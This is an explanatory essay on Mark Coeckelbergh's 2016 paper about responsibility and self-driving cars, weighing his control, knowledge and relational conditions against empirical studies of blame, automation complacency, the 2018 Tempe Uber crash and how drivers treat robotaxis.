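# Mark Coeckelbergh on self-driving cars, responsibility and moral phenomenology

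## The paper and its three conditions for responsibility

*Responsibility and the Moral Phenomenology of Using Self-Driving Cars* is a ten-page paper by Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, published in the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence* in November 2016. A self-driving car takes over steering, braking and watching the road. Coeckelbergh asks how this changes what the person inside and other people in traffic experience, and whether anyone can then be responsible for the driving. He is mostly pessimistic. He argues that responsibility requires control, knowledge and a perceived relation to other people, and that self-driving cars weaken all three for the people who use them.

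The paper grew out of a shorter one, *Responsibility, Robots, and Humans* (2014), which Coeckelbergh gave at the Robo-Philosophy conference in Aarhus, Denmark. A five-page reply by Michael Funk directly follows it in the proceedings, according to dblp's *Robophilosophy 2014* listing. Funk, a philosopher of technology at the Technical University of Dresden, had written with Coeckelbergh on musical gestures the year before. His reply reworks his comments from the conference's panel discussion on robots and responsibility.

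### Traffic seen from above

Before 2016, philosophers writing about self-driving cars often discussed crashes. Some adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *What would you do if you saw a self-driving car*, an extract from his 2022 book *Robot Ethics*, Coeckelbergh gives a version in which a car can carry on and kill five pedestrians or change course and kill one. Others hoped to build ethical reasoning into the car, making it what Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had called a "moral machine" in a 2009 book. Philosophers who discussed the human user usually asked whether someone who had not been driving could be to blame for an accident.

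Coeckelbergh grants that crash scenarios may help designers build safer systems and may help philosophers think about human ethics. But he objects that they are written from a "god's eye" point of view, because the writer knows where everybody is and who dies under each option. Drivers, passengers and pedestrians each see only part of the road, briefly, and have to act on what they see.

The complaint has a limit, because an engineer who writes a car's braking rules has to decide in advance for thousands of streets, and a view from outside seems right for that job. But Coeckelbergh wants to know under what conditions people can act responsibly, not only to tell them that they should.

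He had gone further in a plenary lecture at the 2014 conference. According to the abstract in the programme, Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy* (2014), he argued that "moral machines" are impossible because nobody can fully describe, from an external point of view, the demands and responses that pass between people, let alone program them. The 2016 paper doesn't need so strong a claim, because even if engineers could build a morally perfect car, his questions about the person sitting in it would remain.

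This approach is called moral phenomenology. Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that studies things as they appear to the person experiencing them. Coeckelbergh's version of moral phenomenology studies how situations and other people appear from the first-person point of view, and what that means for acting morally. In metaethics, the same term usually refers to a different inquiry, into what it is like to make a moral judgement and whether the experience presents morality as objective. Coeckelbergh adds that something always mediates our access to reality. In traffic, it is largely technology, such as the speed of the car or the metal shell around the other driver.

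Coeckelbergh relies on description, which readers can compare with their own experience on the road. He ran no experiments and interviewed no drivers, and he ends by calling for more research into what actually happens to people's experience.

### Control and knowledge

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people deserve praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that force or ignorance can stop an act from being voluntary. Coeckelbergh takes two conditions for responsibility from this.

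The control condition requires the agent to control what she is doing. A driver is responsible for her driving because she controls her car, whereas nobody is responsible for the weather. The knowledge condition requires the agent to know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh gives the example of a sleeper, who is not responsible for what she does. If a driver is awake and sees that her car will probably injure or kill a pedestrian unless she brakes or turns, she is responsible for whatever she does next.

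A driver who falls asleep at the wheel knows nothing at the moment of the crash, yet most people would blame her for setting out exhausted. Aristotle remarks in the same book that lawmakers likewise punish drunken offenders even for what they did in ignorance, since they could have stayed sober. Coeckelbergh's working account does not cover ignorance that people bring on themselves. Later in the paper, he allows that knowing the general risks of using a car may give a person some responsibility, but he distinguishes this from knowing the traffic situation she is in.

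That traffic situation matters because Coeckelbergh reads the knowledge condition broadly. Besides knowing how to work the pedals, the driver must know the road, what lies beside it and what the rest of the traffic is doing, because otherwise she cannot respond to them. Aristotle would probably not have objected, since his own list of the things an agent may be ignorant of includes the person she is acting on. But Coeckelbergh has a different kind of knowledge in mind, closer to sustained attention than to a stock of facts. He calls it engagement, meaning active involvement with one's surroundings and other people through perception and action, and he writes that a failure to act responsibly is a failure to engage.

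### Responsibility to someone

So far the account concerns one agent and her action. Coeckelbergh thinks this leaves out the point of responsibility, which is that people owe it to one another. He draws on the philosopher of law Antony Duff, who holds in *Answering for Crime* (2007) that to be responsible is to be answerable, always to someone with the standing to call one to account. Coeckelbergh also writes that responsibility is always responsibility to someone, citing *The Mark of Responsibility* (2003) by John Gardner, another philosopher of law.

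Duff supports that claim, but Gardner only partly does. In the essay that Coeckelbergh cites, Gardner describes responsibility in its basic sense as the ability to offer justifications and excuses, to explain oneself as a rational being. In *Relations of Responsibility*, Gardner (2011) then confirmed that he did not regard this basic responsibility as relational, because a person can owe someone the use of an ability but not the ability itself. He accepts that "responsible" has another sense, close to "accountable", which works the way Duff describes. This is therefore a small problem for Coeckelbergh, and dropping the word "always" would mostly fix it.

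A bigger difference is who the "someone" is. For Duff it is whoever may demand an explanation, which for a crime is normally the political community, acting through its police and courts. A driver answers to a court even if she never thought about it while driving. For Coeckelbergh the "someone" is the person whom the action may affect, such as a pedestrian or passenger, and he requires that the driver perceive that person. Duff's definition, as Gardner restates it, has no such requirement. It is Coeckelbergh's own, and it comes from phenomenology rather than the philosophy of law.

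His relational condition requires a morally relevant relation between the agent and the other person, and the agent must be aware of it. It is enough that the other is a human being. The relation may also extend to animals, and perhaps to all living things, but Coeckelbergh leaves that to the reader's preferred ethics. Closer relationships bring further duties. Someone may owe care to a relative, for example, but only have to avoid harming a stranger. Sharing the road also creates a relationship of this sort, and a driver will do different things to keep her passengers safe than to keep pedestrians safe.

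Gardner separates the claim that accountability needs an addressee from the claim that it must rest on a prior relationship, such as friendship or citizenship. He accepts the first and doubts the second, while Duff tends to hold both. Coeckelbergh sides with Duff, but he counts common humanity as a relationship, so almost every encounter on a road meets the requirement.

Awareness is the harder part to satisfy. The other person has to appear to the agent as an other, someone who matters morally, and not as a thing or part of the scenery. Coeckelbergh's examples of failure are a disguised figure lying on a foggy road and a person seen as a "monster".

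Coeckelbergh keeps Aristotle's account and combines it with the relational condition in one formula: we are responsible for what we do to others whom our actions might affect. "For what we do" expresses responsibility-for, which requires control and knowledge, while "to others" expresses responsibility-to, which adds the relational condition. A driver is responsible for her driving only if she alone is driving, she knows how to operate the car and what is going on around it, and she experiences the people around her as people towards whom she should act responsibly. The formula also covers possible effects. Driving is risky, so a responsible driver has to imagine how her actions could affect others before she acts, which Coeckelbergh counts as a use of moral imagination.

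All three conditions are necessary, so a technology can undo a person's responsibility by defeating just one of them. Each condition that a philosopher adds also shrinks the set of people who count as responsible. This is an odd effect for the relational condition to have, since Coeckelbergh introduced it to give other people more weight. Read strictly, it excuses a driver who fails to see others as others, and she may be the driver we most want to blame.

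The account also stays centred on a single human agent, even when it adds other people. Coeckelbergh later grew less comfortable with that. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) doubt that the traditional understanding of responsibility can cope with new technology, mostly because it focuses narrowly on the self-sufficient individual. Autonomous driving is one of their examples.

### Exercising responsibility and ascribing it

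People exercise responsibility when they act responsibly, and ascribe it when they hold someone responsible, rightly or wrongly. A driver who slows down near a school exercises responsibility, and a judge who convicts a driver of speeding there ascribes it. Coeckelbergh names both from the start, asks what makes them possible, and gives one set of conditions for both. He concludes that if a driver could not perceive the person she hit, she could not exercise responsibility and others cannot ascribe it to her.

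There is a case for treating them together. Gardner thinks that basic responsibility extends from the time someone acts to the time they are asked to account for it. It combines the ability to act on reasons with the ability to give those reasons afterwards. Someone who had no reasons in mind when they acted can't honestly give any later.

But someone who could not have acted responsibly can still be held to account. Gardner also describes what Ronald Dworkin named consequential responsibility, which falls on whoever has to bear the unwelcome consequences of a wrong, even if someone else committed it. Parents who pay for a window that their child broke did not control the ball and may not have known about the game. This example does not refute Coeckelbergh, who is writing about moral responsibility, but it does show that he needs an argument to get from "she could not have acted responsibly"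 to "nobody may hold her to account".

Coeckelbergh points out that driving relies on tacit knowledge, so a good driver may know what she is doing but be unable to put it into words. He asks whether this is a problem for responsibility and leaves the question open. It looks like one on an answerability view, because a driver might respond well to a child in the road and still have little to say when asked why she did what she did.

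### Partial and full automation

How far this applies to a car depends on how much of the driving the car does. Under partial automation, the car steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and step in when necessary. Under full automation, the human inside has no driving task.

Engineers use a finer scale with six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that dates from 2014. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2, which is partial automation in the sense just given, it handles both while the human keeps watch. At level 3 the human may stop watching under certain conditions but has to take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car needs no human backup within set limits, such as one mapped part of a city, and at level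 5 it has no such limits. SAE classes levels 0 to 2 as driver support and levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, as The Robot Report explains. A passenger has no driving to do in a level 5 car or in a level 4 car that stays within its limits, so both count as full automation for questions about her responsibility.

Coeckelbergh does not use these levels. His main argument assumes that all agency has passed to the machine, which makes the human a passenger, and he treats the "semiautomated" car as a complication to add afterwards. He also considered this complication in a short piece for Philosophie.ch (August 2016), where he asked whether people can stay attentive at all once an autopilot has taken over the steering.

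## Control and knowledge when the driver becomes a passenger

### What ordinary drivers know

Coeckelbergh starts with the ordinary car because he thinks human drivers already have trouble meeting the knowledge condition. A car gives its driver far more power than any human or animal body has, and our senses developed long before such machines existed. He doubts that anyone can be properly aware of their surroundings at 100 miles an hour or on busy city streets. A driver who brakes for a child does so faster than she could think it through, so she may not know what she is doing at that moment, let alone what she ought to do.

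Coeckelbergh cites Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) on the general knowledge that cars are dangerous, but this knowledge doesn't much help a driver who has become a passenger. She can know the accident statistics by heart and still not know that a cyclist is about to come out from behind the next van. Coeckelbergh concludes that the Aristotelian account "is in trouble", and adds that only philosophers thinking about self-driving cars have time for moral reasoning.

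This is too strong, at least about the lack of time. Aristotle says in Book III that we call acts done on the spur of the moment voluntary, even though nobody deliberated about them. He thinks sudden danger is the better test of courage, because someone with no time to calculate has to act from character. A driver who habitually slows down beside parked cars doesn't need to reason about the child. She also usually chooses her speed, so if she can't take in a street at 60 miles an hour, she can drive at 20.

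Coeckelbergh's argument also requires that most ordinary drivers meet his test for responsibility. If speed and tacit skill were enough to rule out responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for a crash today, and self-driving cars would take little responsibility away. It seems better to read him as saying that ordinary drivers know less than we assume, and that automation makes this worse.

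### The passenger argument

His main argument about the user of a self-driving car runs roughly like this:

1. When the car does all the driving, the user does not control it.
2. She does not really know what the car is doing either, and she lacks a driver's knowledge of the traffic around her.
3. She has therefore stopped being a driver and become a passenger.
4. Passengers are not responsible for what the driver does.
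5. So she cannot exercise responsibility for the driving, and others cannot ascribe it to her.

Coeckelbergh assumes here that all agency has passed to the machine, so the passenger's lack of control would be enough to show that she is not responsible. This helps his argument, because his claim about knowledge is weaker. He says only that a passenger does not usually engage with her surroundings, and a nervous passenger might watch every junction. She might know the traffic situation very well and still be unable to do anything about it.

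Most people would accept that passengers are not responsible for the driving, but passengers are still responsible for their own conduct. Someone who tells a taxi driver to run a red light shares the blame for what happens next, and someone who sees a child in the road and keeps quiet probably does too. The user of a self-driving car with a stop button is in a similar position. Coeckelbergh could reply that a working stop button leaves her some agency, so his assumption no longer holds. That seems right, but it means his argument covers fewer cars than it first appears to.

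The comparison with a taxi also fails because a taxi has a driver who can answer for hitting someone. Coeckelbergh thinks a machine may have control of a car, but he doubts that it "knows" what it is doing, since knowing seems to require consciousness. So the user, as a passenger, is not responsible, and there is no driver to hold responsible instead.

### Earlier choices

One objection is that the discussion so far covers only the trip, and the user made choices before it. We blame drunk drivers and drivers who fall asleep because of their earlier choices. Aristotle also mentions a man who can't call back a stone once he has thrown it, although throwing it was up to him. Perhaps someone who tells a self-driving car to take her across town is in the same position. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing, because it traces responsibility for a later event back to a time when the person still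 had control and knowledge.

How much responsibility follows from the earlier choice depends on whether that choice was a bad one. Getting drunk before driving is reckless, but getting into a self-driving car may not be. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin assume that such cars will have fewer and less severe accidents than the average driver, and they consider the question of responsibility moot if this is false. If they are right, a person who lets the car drive has made the road safer, and it would be strange to treat her like a drunk driver. She still exposes others to some risk, as every motorist does, which fits the limited responsibility that Coeckelbergh allows for. She would bear more responsibility if she had ignored a warning about a broken sensor.

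The objection is much stronger against someone who is supposed to supervise a partly automated car and stops watching, because her ignorance of the road is her own doing. At the moment of the crash she can't act responsibly, as Coeckelbergh says, but other people can hold her to account for having looked away. His conclusion about exercising responsibility therefore applies to her, but his conclusion about ascribing it does not, unless she could not help losing attention.

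### Supervising a partly automated car

Under partial automation, the human might still meet some of the requirements for responsibility, but Coeckelbergh isn't hopeful. People may lose some of their skill if they drive less, and may pay less attention when they supervise than when they steer. He expects these problems to affect the human's own driving too, because she is no longer used to it. She may then miss what matters morally in a situation, or fail to see others as others. In his view, some of the basis for responsibility may remain, but much of it may already be gone.

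People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Arizona. Its investigators draw on studies of air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. The problem, usually called automation complacency, gets worse as the system becomes more reliable, because people are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. A carmaker that improves its system without making it perfect may therefore make the person behind the wheel less attentive.

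Making drivers look at the road doesn't fully solve this. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) describe an experiment in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but the drivers still failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle. Wen and colleagues conclude that the key part of engagement is cognitive. Since the drivers had the obstacle in plain view, this is good evidence for Coeckelbergh's view that knowing a traffic situation takes active involvement.

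*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* provides some evidence from real roads between January 2015 and August 2025. Distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors in crashes of cars with low-level automation, against 9.8% for other motor vehicles. For fatigue, the figures were 18.5% and 12.1%. Both differences are in the direction Coeckelbergh would predict, but journalists may be keener to report a crash when the driver of an automated car was on the phone. Speeding was also more common, at 24.0% against 13.1%, which disengagement doesn't obviously explain. Different kinds of people may be buying these cars.

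Coeckelbergh is also interested in how all this feels to the driver. Psychologists study something close to this, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. On one influential account, it arises when the brain predicts the result of a movement and the prediction matches what happens. Wen and colleagues think this is too simple for a car that shares the steering, because the driver's predictions will rarely match its motion exactly. Whether the car goes where she intended may matter more. They worry that a driver who has lost the feeling of agency will treat a car that needs constant supervision as one that will warn her when it needs help.

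In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier work in which people's sense of agency tended to decline as automation increased. People who feel that they did not cause something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. The team, at Delft University of Technology, then tested how responsible drivers feel. They put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the participants had no pedals. Each drove one trial by hand and eight with automated steering, overtaking slower traffic on a two-lane road. In four of the automated trials, human and machine steered together. In the other four, the driver could take over completely by applying enough force to the wheel.

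In every automated trial, the steering silently failed and the car headed for a motorcyclist, so participants had to step in. Afterwards, they rated how responsible they had felt for the driving on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers expected higher ratings from people who took over more often or moved the car further from its planned path. They found no reliable link with either (p = 0.900 for takeovers and p = 0.769 for path deviation, with a significance threshold of 0.05).

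The written comments were more varied. One participant felt less responsible when physically disengaged from the wheel, and another felt less responsible when the wheel forced the car into a move. A third knew the responsibility was theirs even when they were not actively steering. Some participants felt more responsible in dangerous moments, such as overtaking, and less responsible on monotonous stretches of straight road.

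George and colleagues call their results preliminary, and 24 people aged 23 to 36 from one university are too few to rule out a link. Each trial lasted under two minutes, and the participants knew that the automation might fail, so they had little chance to become complacent. Still, their comments count against a simple version of Coeckelbergh's account, in which people feel less responsible as they do less with their hands. At least some people seem to feel responsible because they know that supervising is their job. The study doesn't show whether that feeling would last through a year of uneventful commuting.

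The experiment can't test for lost skill either, since about 14 minutes of driving is far too short to forget how to drive. Automation researchers recognise skill loss as a concern, but Coeckelbergh's further claim, that it would undermine responsibility even when the human takes the wheel, still rests mostly on plausibility.

### Whom people blame

In most experiments, people don't blame the human less, even if partial automation weakens control and knowledge. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and others (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

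People seemed to blame a machine driver less when a human was on board as backup. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that was the main driver received an average rating of 68 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility when its backup was also a machine, and 57.2 for the same mistake when its backup was human.

Awad and colleagues did not tell participants whether the human could realistically have prevented the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this factor in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 people, excluded 12 who failed attention checks, and gave each participant one of five stories. In every story, a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, and crashed when she didn't. She was paying attention, briefly distracted or distracted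 for longer. When she was distracted, it was either by something she chose to do, such as looking for a podcast, or by her mind wandering to dinner or holiday plans.

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but this had no significant effect on how responsible they held her. In the researchers' model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Participants also blamed the driver about as much when her mind wandered as when she chose to be distracted, although the researchers are unsure how well participants grasped that difference.

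Beckers and colleagues think that this blame may be unreasonable, because responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome. Coeckelbergh would presumably agree. But many participants gave reasons similar to the objection from earlier choices. They said the driver had chosen to use such a car, should have known it could fail, and had been instructed in the manual to supervise it. This view has some merit, but its weak point is the assumption that she knew what she was taking on. Four in five participants had never or only rarely driven a partly automated car, and few mentioned how hard it is to stay alert while a machine drives. A driver who is also unaware of this has not knowingly accepted the risk that her attention will fail.

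The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this sort of situation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers.

People can be blamed for a crash even when they have no driving to do. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about an imagined self-driving ambulance whose crew need not touch the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be primarily responsible if it crashed on a non-emergency trip, 21 (61.8%) chose the crew and eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer. For emergency trips, 19 chose the crew.

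These respondents were judging people in their own profession, and they may have assumed that a professional crew watches the road whatever the car can do. The sample is also tiny. For ordinary fully automated cars, people in several earlier studies mostly blamed the manufacturer, which is closer to what we would expect from the passenger argument. These findings show that people readily ascribe responsibility where Coeckelbergh thinks its conditions are missing, though they cannot show whom we *should* blame. If he is right, much of that blame is unfair.

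### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The system did all the driving along a fixed test route, but for Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, the automation was only partial because she had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

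According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the operator to handle the emergency. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

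She was not driving, so by Coeckelbergh's measure she did not have control. But she had a working steering wheel and brake pedal, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It would be odd to say she lacked control in the way a back-seat passenger does. For people who supervise machines, the control condition should probably include the power to step in, provided they have a realistic chance of using it in time.

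The answer is clearer for the knowledge condition. Vasquez told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and if Vasquez didn't see her, she didn't know what the car was about to do. But the NTSB found that Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone. On either account she was not watching the road, although reading messages for her employer would be a better excuse than watching television.

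The operator seems to have brought her ignorance on herself, since she chose to look down, but she did so in a job that makes almost anyone's attention drift. The NTSB described her distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had made her job harder. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked the videos of its operators, and it had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors.

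Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash like this was bound to happen with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

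Elish's term "moral crumple zone" suits an operator who could have done little, but Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by looking up a few seconds earlier. The legal outcome does fit the term, since she was the only one to face criminal charges. Reasoning from earlier choices supports holding her responsible for not watching. It also supports holding responsible the people at Uber, who had plenty of time to think when they decided how the car would brake and how many operators it would carry.

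## Responsibility to others on the road

Rafaela Vasquez saw Elaine Herzberg for about a second, if she saw her at all. On Coeckelbergh's account, this bears on both the knowledge condition and his relational condition, which requires a driver to perceive the other as someone who matters morally.

Coeckelbergh illustrates this with two examples. In one, someone disguises herself so that she doesn't look human, or even alive, and lies down on a dark, foggy road. Coeckelbergh writes that a driver who hits her without perceiving her could not have exercised responsibility towards her, and that we cannot ascribe responsibility to the driver either. In the other, an observer sees a person but takes her for a "monster" or a piece of "dirt". The observer cannot exercise responsibility towards that person because the observer perceives no morally relevant relation.

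The fog example is convincing, but the relational condition isn't needed to explain it. The driver has no idea that anyone is there, so she already fails the knowledge condition.

The "monster" example depends on what kind of mistake the observer makes. A driver at dusk who takes a man under a blanket for a bag of rubbish has misperceived him, much like the driver in the fog. But if a driver sees that a homeless man is lying in the road and thinks of him as dirt, she has not misperceived him, and her failure to see him as a person looks like a fault in her. Aristotle similarly argues in Book III that ignorance of the particular circumstances can excuse someone, but ignorance of how one ought to act cannot. He thinks all wicked people have this second kind of ignorance.

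The condition seems plausible for exercising responsibility but implausible for ascribing it. As long as the driver regards the man as dirt, she can't respond to him as someone to whom she owes care. She might still steer around him to protect her bumper, but that would not be a response to him. But other people can still hold her responsible afterwards for how she saw him.

Coeckelbergh could reply that he never meant to excuse contempt. In the fog example he rules out ascribing responsibility, but when he discusses the "monster" he mentions only exercising it. The problem with this reply is that he then gives the same conditions for ascribing responsibility as for exercising it. He could also appeal to earlier choices, since someone who never tries to imagine whom her driving might affect may be to blame for that habit. This would cover many of the cases we care about, though a person brought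 up to see certain people as worthless may have had little chance to learn otherwise.

Coeckelbergh can at least say that the contemptuous driver is wrong. In *The moral standing of machines* (2014), he distanced himself from the view that moral standing depends on an entity's properties, and looked instead at moral relations and at what makes it possible to ascribe standing. Taken alone, this leaves it unclear what the driver gets wrong, because she ascribes no standing to the man. But in the 2016 paper he counts the fact that the other person is human as a relation, and the man is human whether or not she cares.

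### Hidden drivers and missing drivers

Coeckelbergh worries that people in ordinary traffic find it harder to feel responsible to drivers, because cars hide the drivers from view and seem to act on their own. A self-driving car has no driver, so people who meet it will perceive its actions as those of a machine. He concludes that the condition for responsibility-to is then "entirely lacking".

Coeckelbergh probably overstates the problem with ordinary cars. Drivers wave each other through, and when someone cuts them off, they get angry at that person and often insult his character, so they know there is somebody in the other car. He could answer that knowing this is different from experiencing it. People sometimes shout things at a car that they would never say to a stranger's face, which supports his point.

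Self-driving cars can still carry passengers, and someone who cuts off a robotaxi may injure them. By Coeckelbergh's own account, the passengers' humanity is enough of a relation to make that person responsible to them. But other road users may not think of the passengers, because they are as hidden as drivers are and a robotaxi may be empty.

Some evidence suggests that people discount the humans behind a machine. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had participants play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. Some played against people and others against an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. In one-off games, both groups were equally likely to cooperate. In repeated games, participants cooperated less with the artificial agent and were more likely to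 exploit it when they expected it to cooperate. Most encounters in traffic are one-off, but someone who passes cars from the same robotaxi fleet every day may come to treat them as one familiar opponent.

Some people have attacked robotaxis with passengers inside. Fortune (2025) reported that a man with a hatchet chased several Cruise taxis around San Francisco, sometimes while people were riding in them. In other attacks in the city, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove too cautiously to get away and left their passengers trapped, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The attackers may be angry at the technology, so we can learn little from them about ordinary road users. But they are a hard case for the relational condition. If an attacker saw only a machine,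 the condition would excuse him for what he did to the passengers, and hardly anyone would accept that.

### How people treat machines that give way

Ordinary drivers seem to be slightly less careful around self-driving cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used 25,906 clips, each about nine seconds long, that Waymo's cars recorded of the traffic around them. Human drivers pulled in front of the Waymo car in 706 cases and in front of another human-driven vehicle in 3,172. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The gap was still smaller in front of a Waymo among cases with similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

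Coeckelbergh would expect this if drivers feel less responsible to a machine, but recordings of the cars' paths can't show what the drivers felt. The effect is also small, and the closest cut-ins, at under five metres, were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%). The drivers who cut in were typically going faster than the car behind them, so the gap was usually growing. Waymo's cars also leave more room ahead, which may affect the gaps that drivers accept. Alhuraish and colleagues don't report whether a human sat behind the wheel. They suggest a more innocent explanation, that drivers have learned how reliably these cars brake and have adjusted their sense of risk.

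Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), asked people how they felt about their choices in games with a human or an AI partner. In one game, the partner took a risk by trusting the participant, who could then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the partner with nothing. The points were worth real money. Among American participants, 75% chose the fair split with a human partner and only 34% with an AI. They knew the partner had trusted them, so distrust can't explain the difference. Across this game and a one-off prisoner's dilemma, Americans who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6, whereas those who exploited a human felt bad about it.

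Guilt is close to what Coeckelbergh means by feeling responsible to someone, so the guilt result supports him more directly than the distances between cars. But an AI partner in an online game has no passengers, while a self-driving car may. The American participants also cooperated less with the AI in the one-off prisoner's dilemma (36% against 49%). Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no difference in that game, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the setting.

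### The car as a quasi-other

Coeckelbergh admits that his picture may be too pessimistic. People see faces and moods in cars, and call them "cute" or "aggressive". If they perceive a self-driving car as though it were an animal or a person, it becomes a quasi-other, and they may feel responsible to it even though it is a machine. He adds that the relation would not be mutual, because the car can at best behave as if it recognised a human driver as an other.

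Robotaxi users seem to have noticed something similar. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), they complained that the cars lacked the small courtesies of human driving, such as flashing the headlights to thank someone. Engineers could easily program the cars to do this, but the flash would not express anyone's gratitude.

People will feel responsible to a car only if they also see it as something that can be wronged. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States to rate entities ranging from a rock to an adult human, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description. A Tesla "Full Self-Driving" car scored below an ant for moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly. Its score for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, was 54.58 out of 100, the highest among 14 AI systems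 and about level with a chimpanzee.

The participants were therefore fairly willing to hold the car responsible, but thought that people could owe it little. This weakens Coeckelbergh's hope, since responsibility-to depends on the other seeming to matter. The result also counts against his prediction that people will see only a machine at work, although some participants may have been thinking of the human supervisor mentioned in the description. The participants also rated a photograph, which is very different from meeting a car at a junction.

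A robotic puppy got the highest moral patiency score of the AI systems, so a friendlier design could perhaps lead drivers to treat self-driving cars with more care. It's doubtful that carmakers should use one, because a driver who brakes to spare the car's feelings is mistaken about whom she is protecting, even if that is better than not braking.

### Reading the machine's "intention"

Coeckelbergh argues that even people who see a self-driving car as a quasi-other will find it hard to tell what it "intends", because humans and machines may "think" differently. A driver who can't tell what the cars around her might do no longer fully knows what she is doing, so self-driving cars could weaken the knowledge condition for everybody else on the road. He considers the reply that people will adapt, but thinks it very uncertain that they will.

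*Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises earlier video research that gives Coeckelbergh some support. Self-driving cars in real traffic often stop for no apparent reason, and some appear to wait for another car but then set off just as it moves. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2021 virtual reality experiment in which 20 people in Leeds crossed a road in front of cars with different driver conditions. Those who thought the car was automated were less likely to cross, and participants perceived less risk when the person in the driver's seat looked attentive. But how much time they had and whether the car yielded mattered most, and people can judge both without seeing a driver.

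These pedestrians were cautious, while the drivers in the Waymo recordings were, if anything, bold. Pedestrians have more to lose, and they may also have had less practice with such cars. A driver who cuts in closely because she expects the car to brake can predict its behavior well enough to exploit it. If the short gaps do show a weaker sense of responsibility-to, they also suggest that Coeckelbergh worried too much about intention, at least in a situation this simple.

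Designers can make it easier for other road users to tell what a self-driving car will do. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, had 40 people take the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality. In half the trials, a band of light around the self-driving car pulsed when the car was going to give way, and nobody told the participants what the light meant. They found the car easier to understand with the light (3.93 against 3.11 out of 5) and felt safer. Their behaviour changed less consistently. Drivers entered the junction about 1.3 seconds sooner, cyclists took about 1.4 seconds longer, and pedestrians showed no significant difference.

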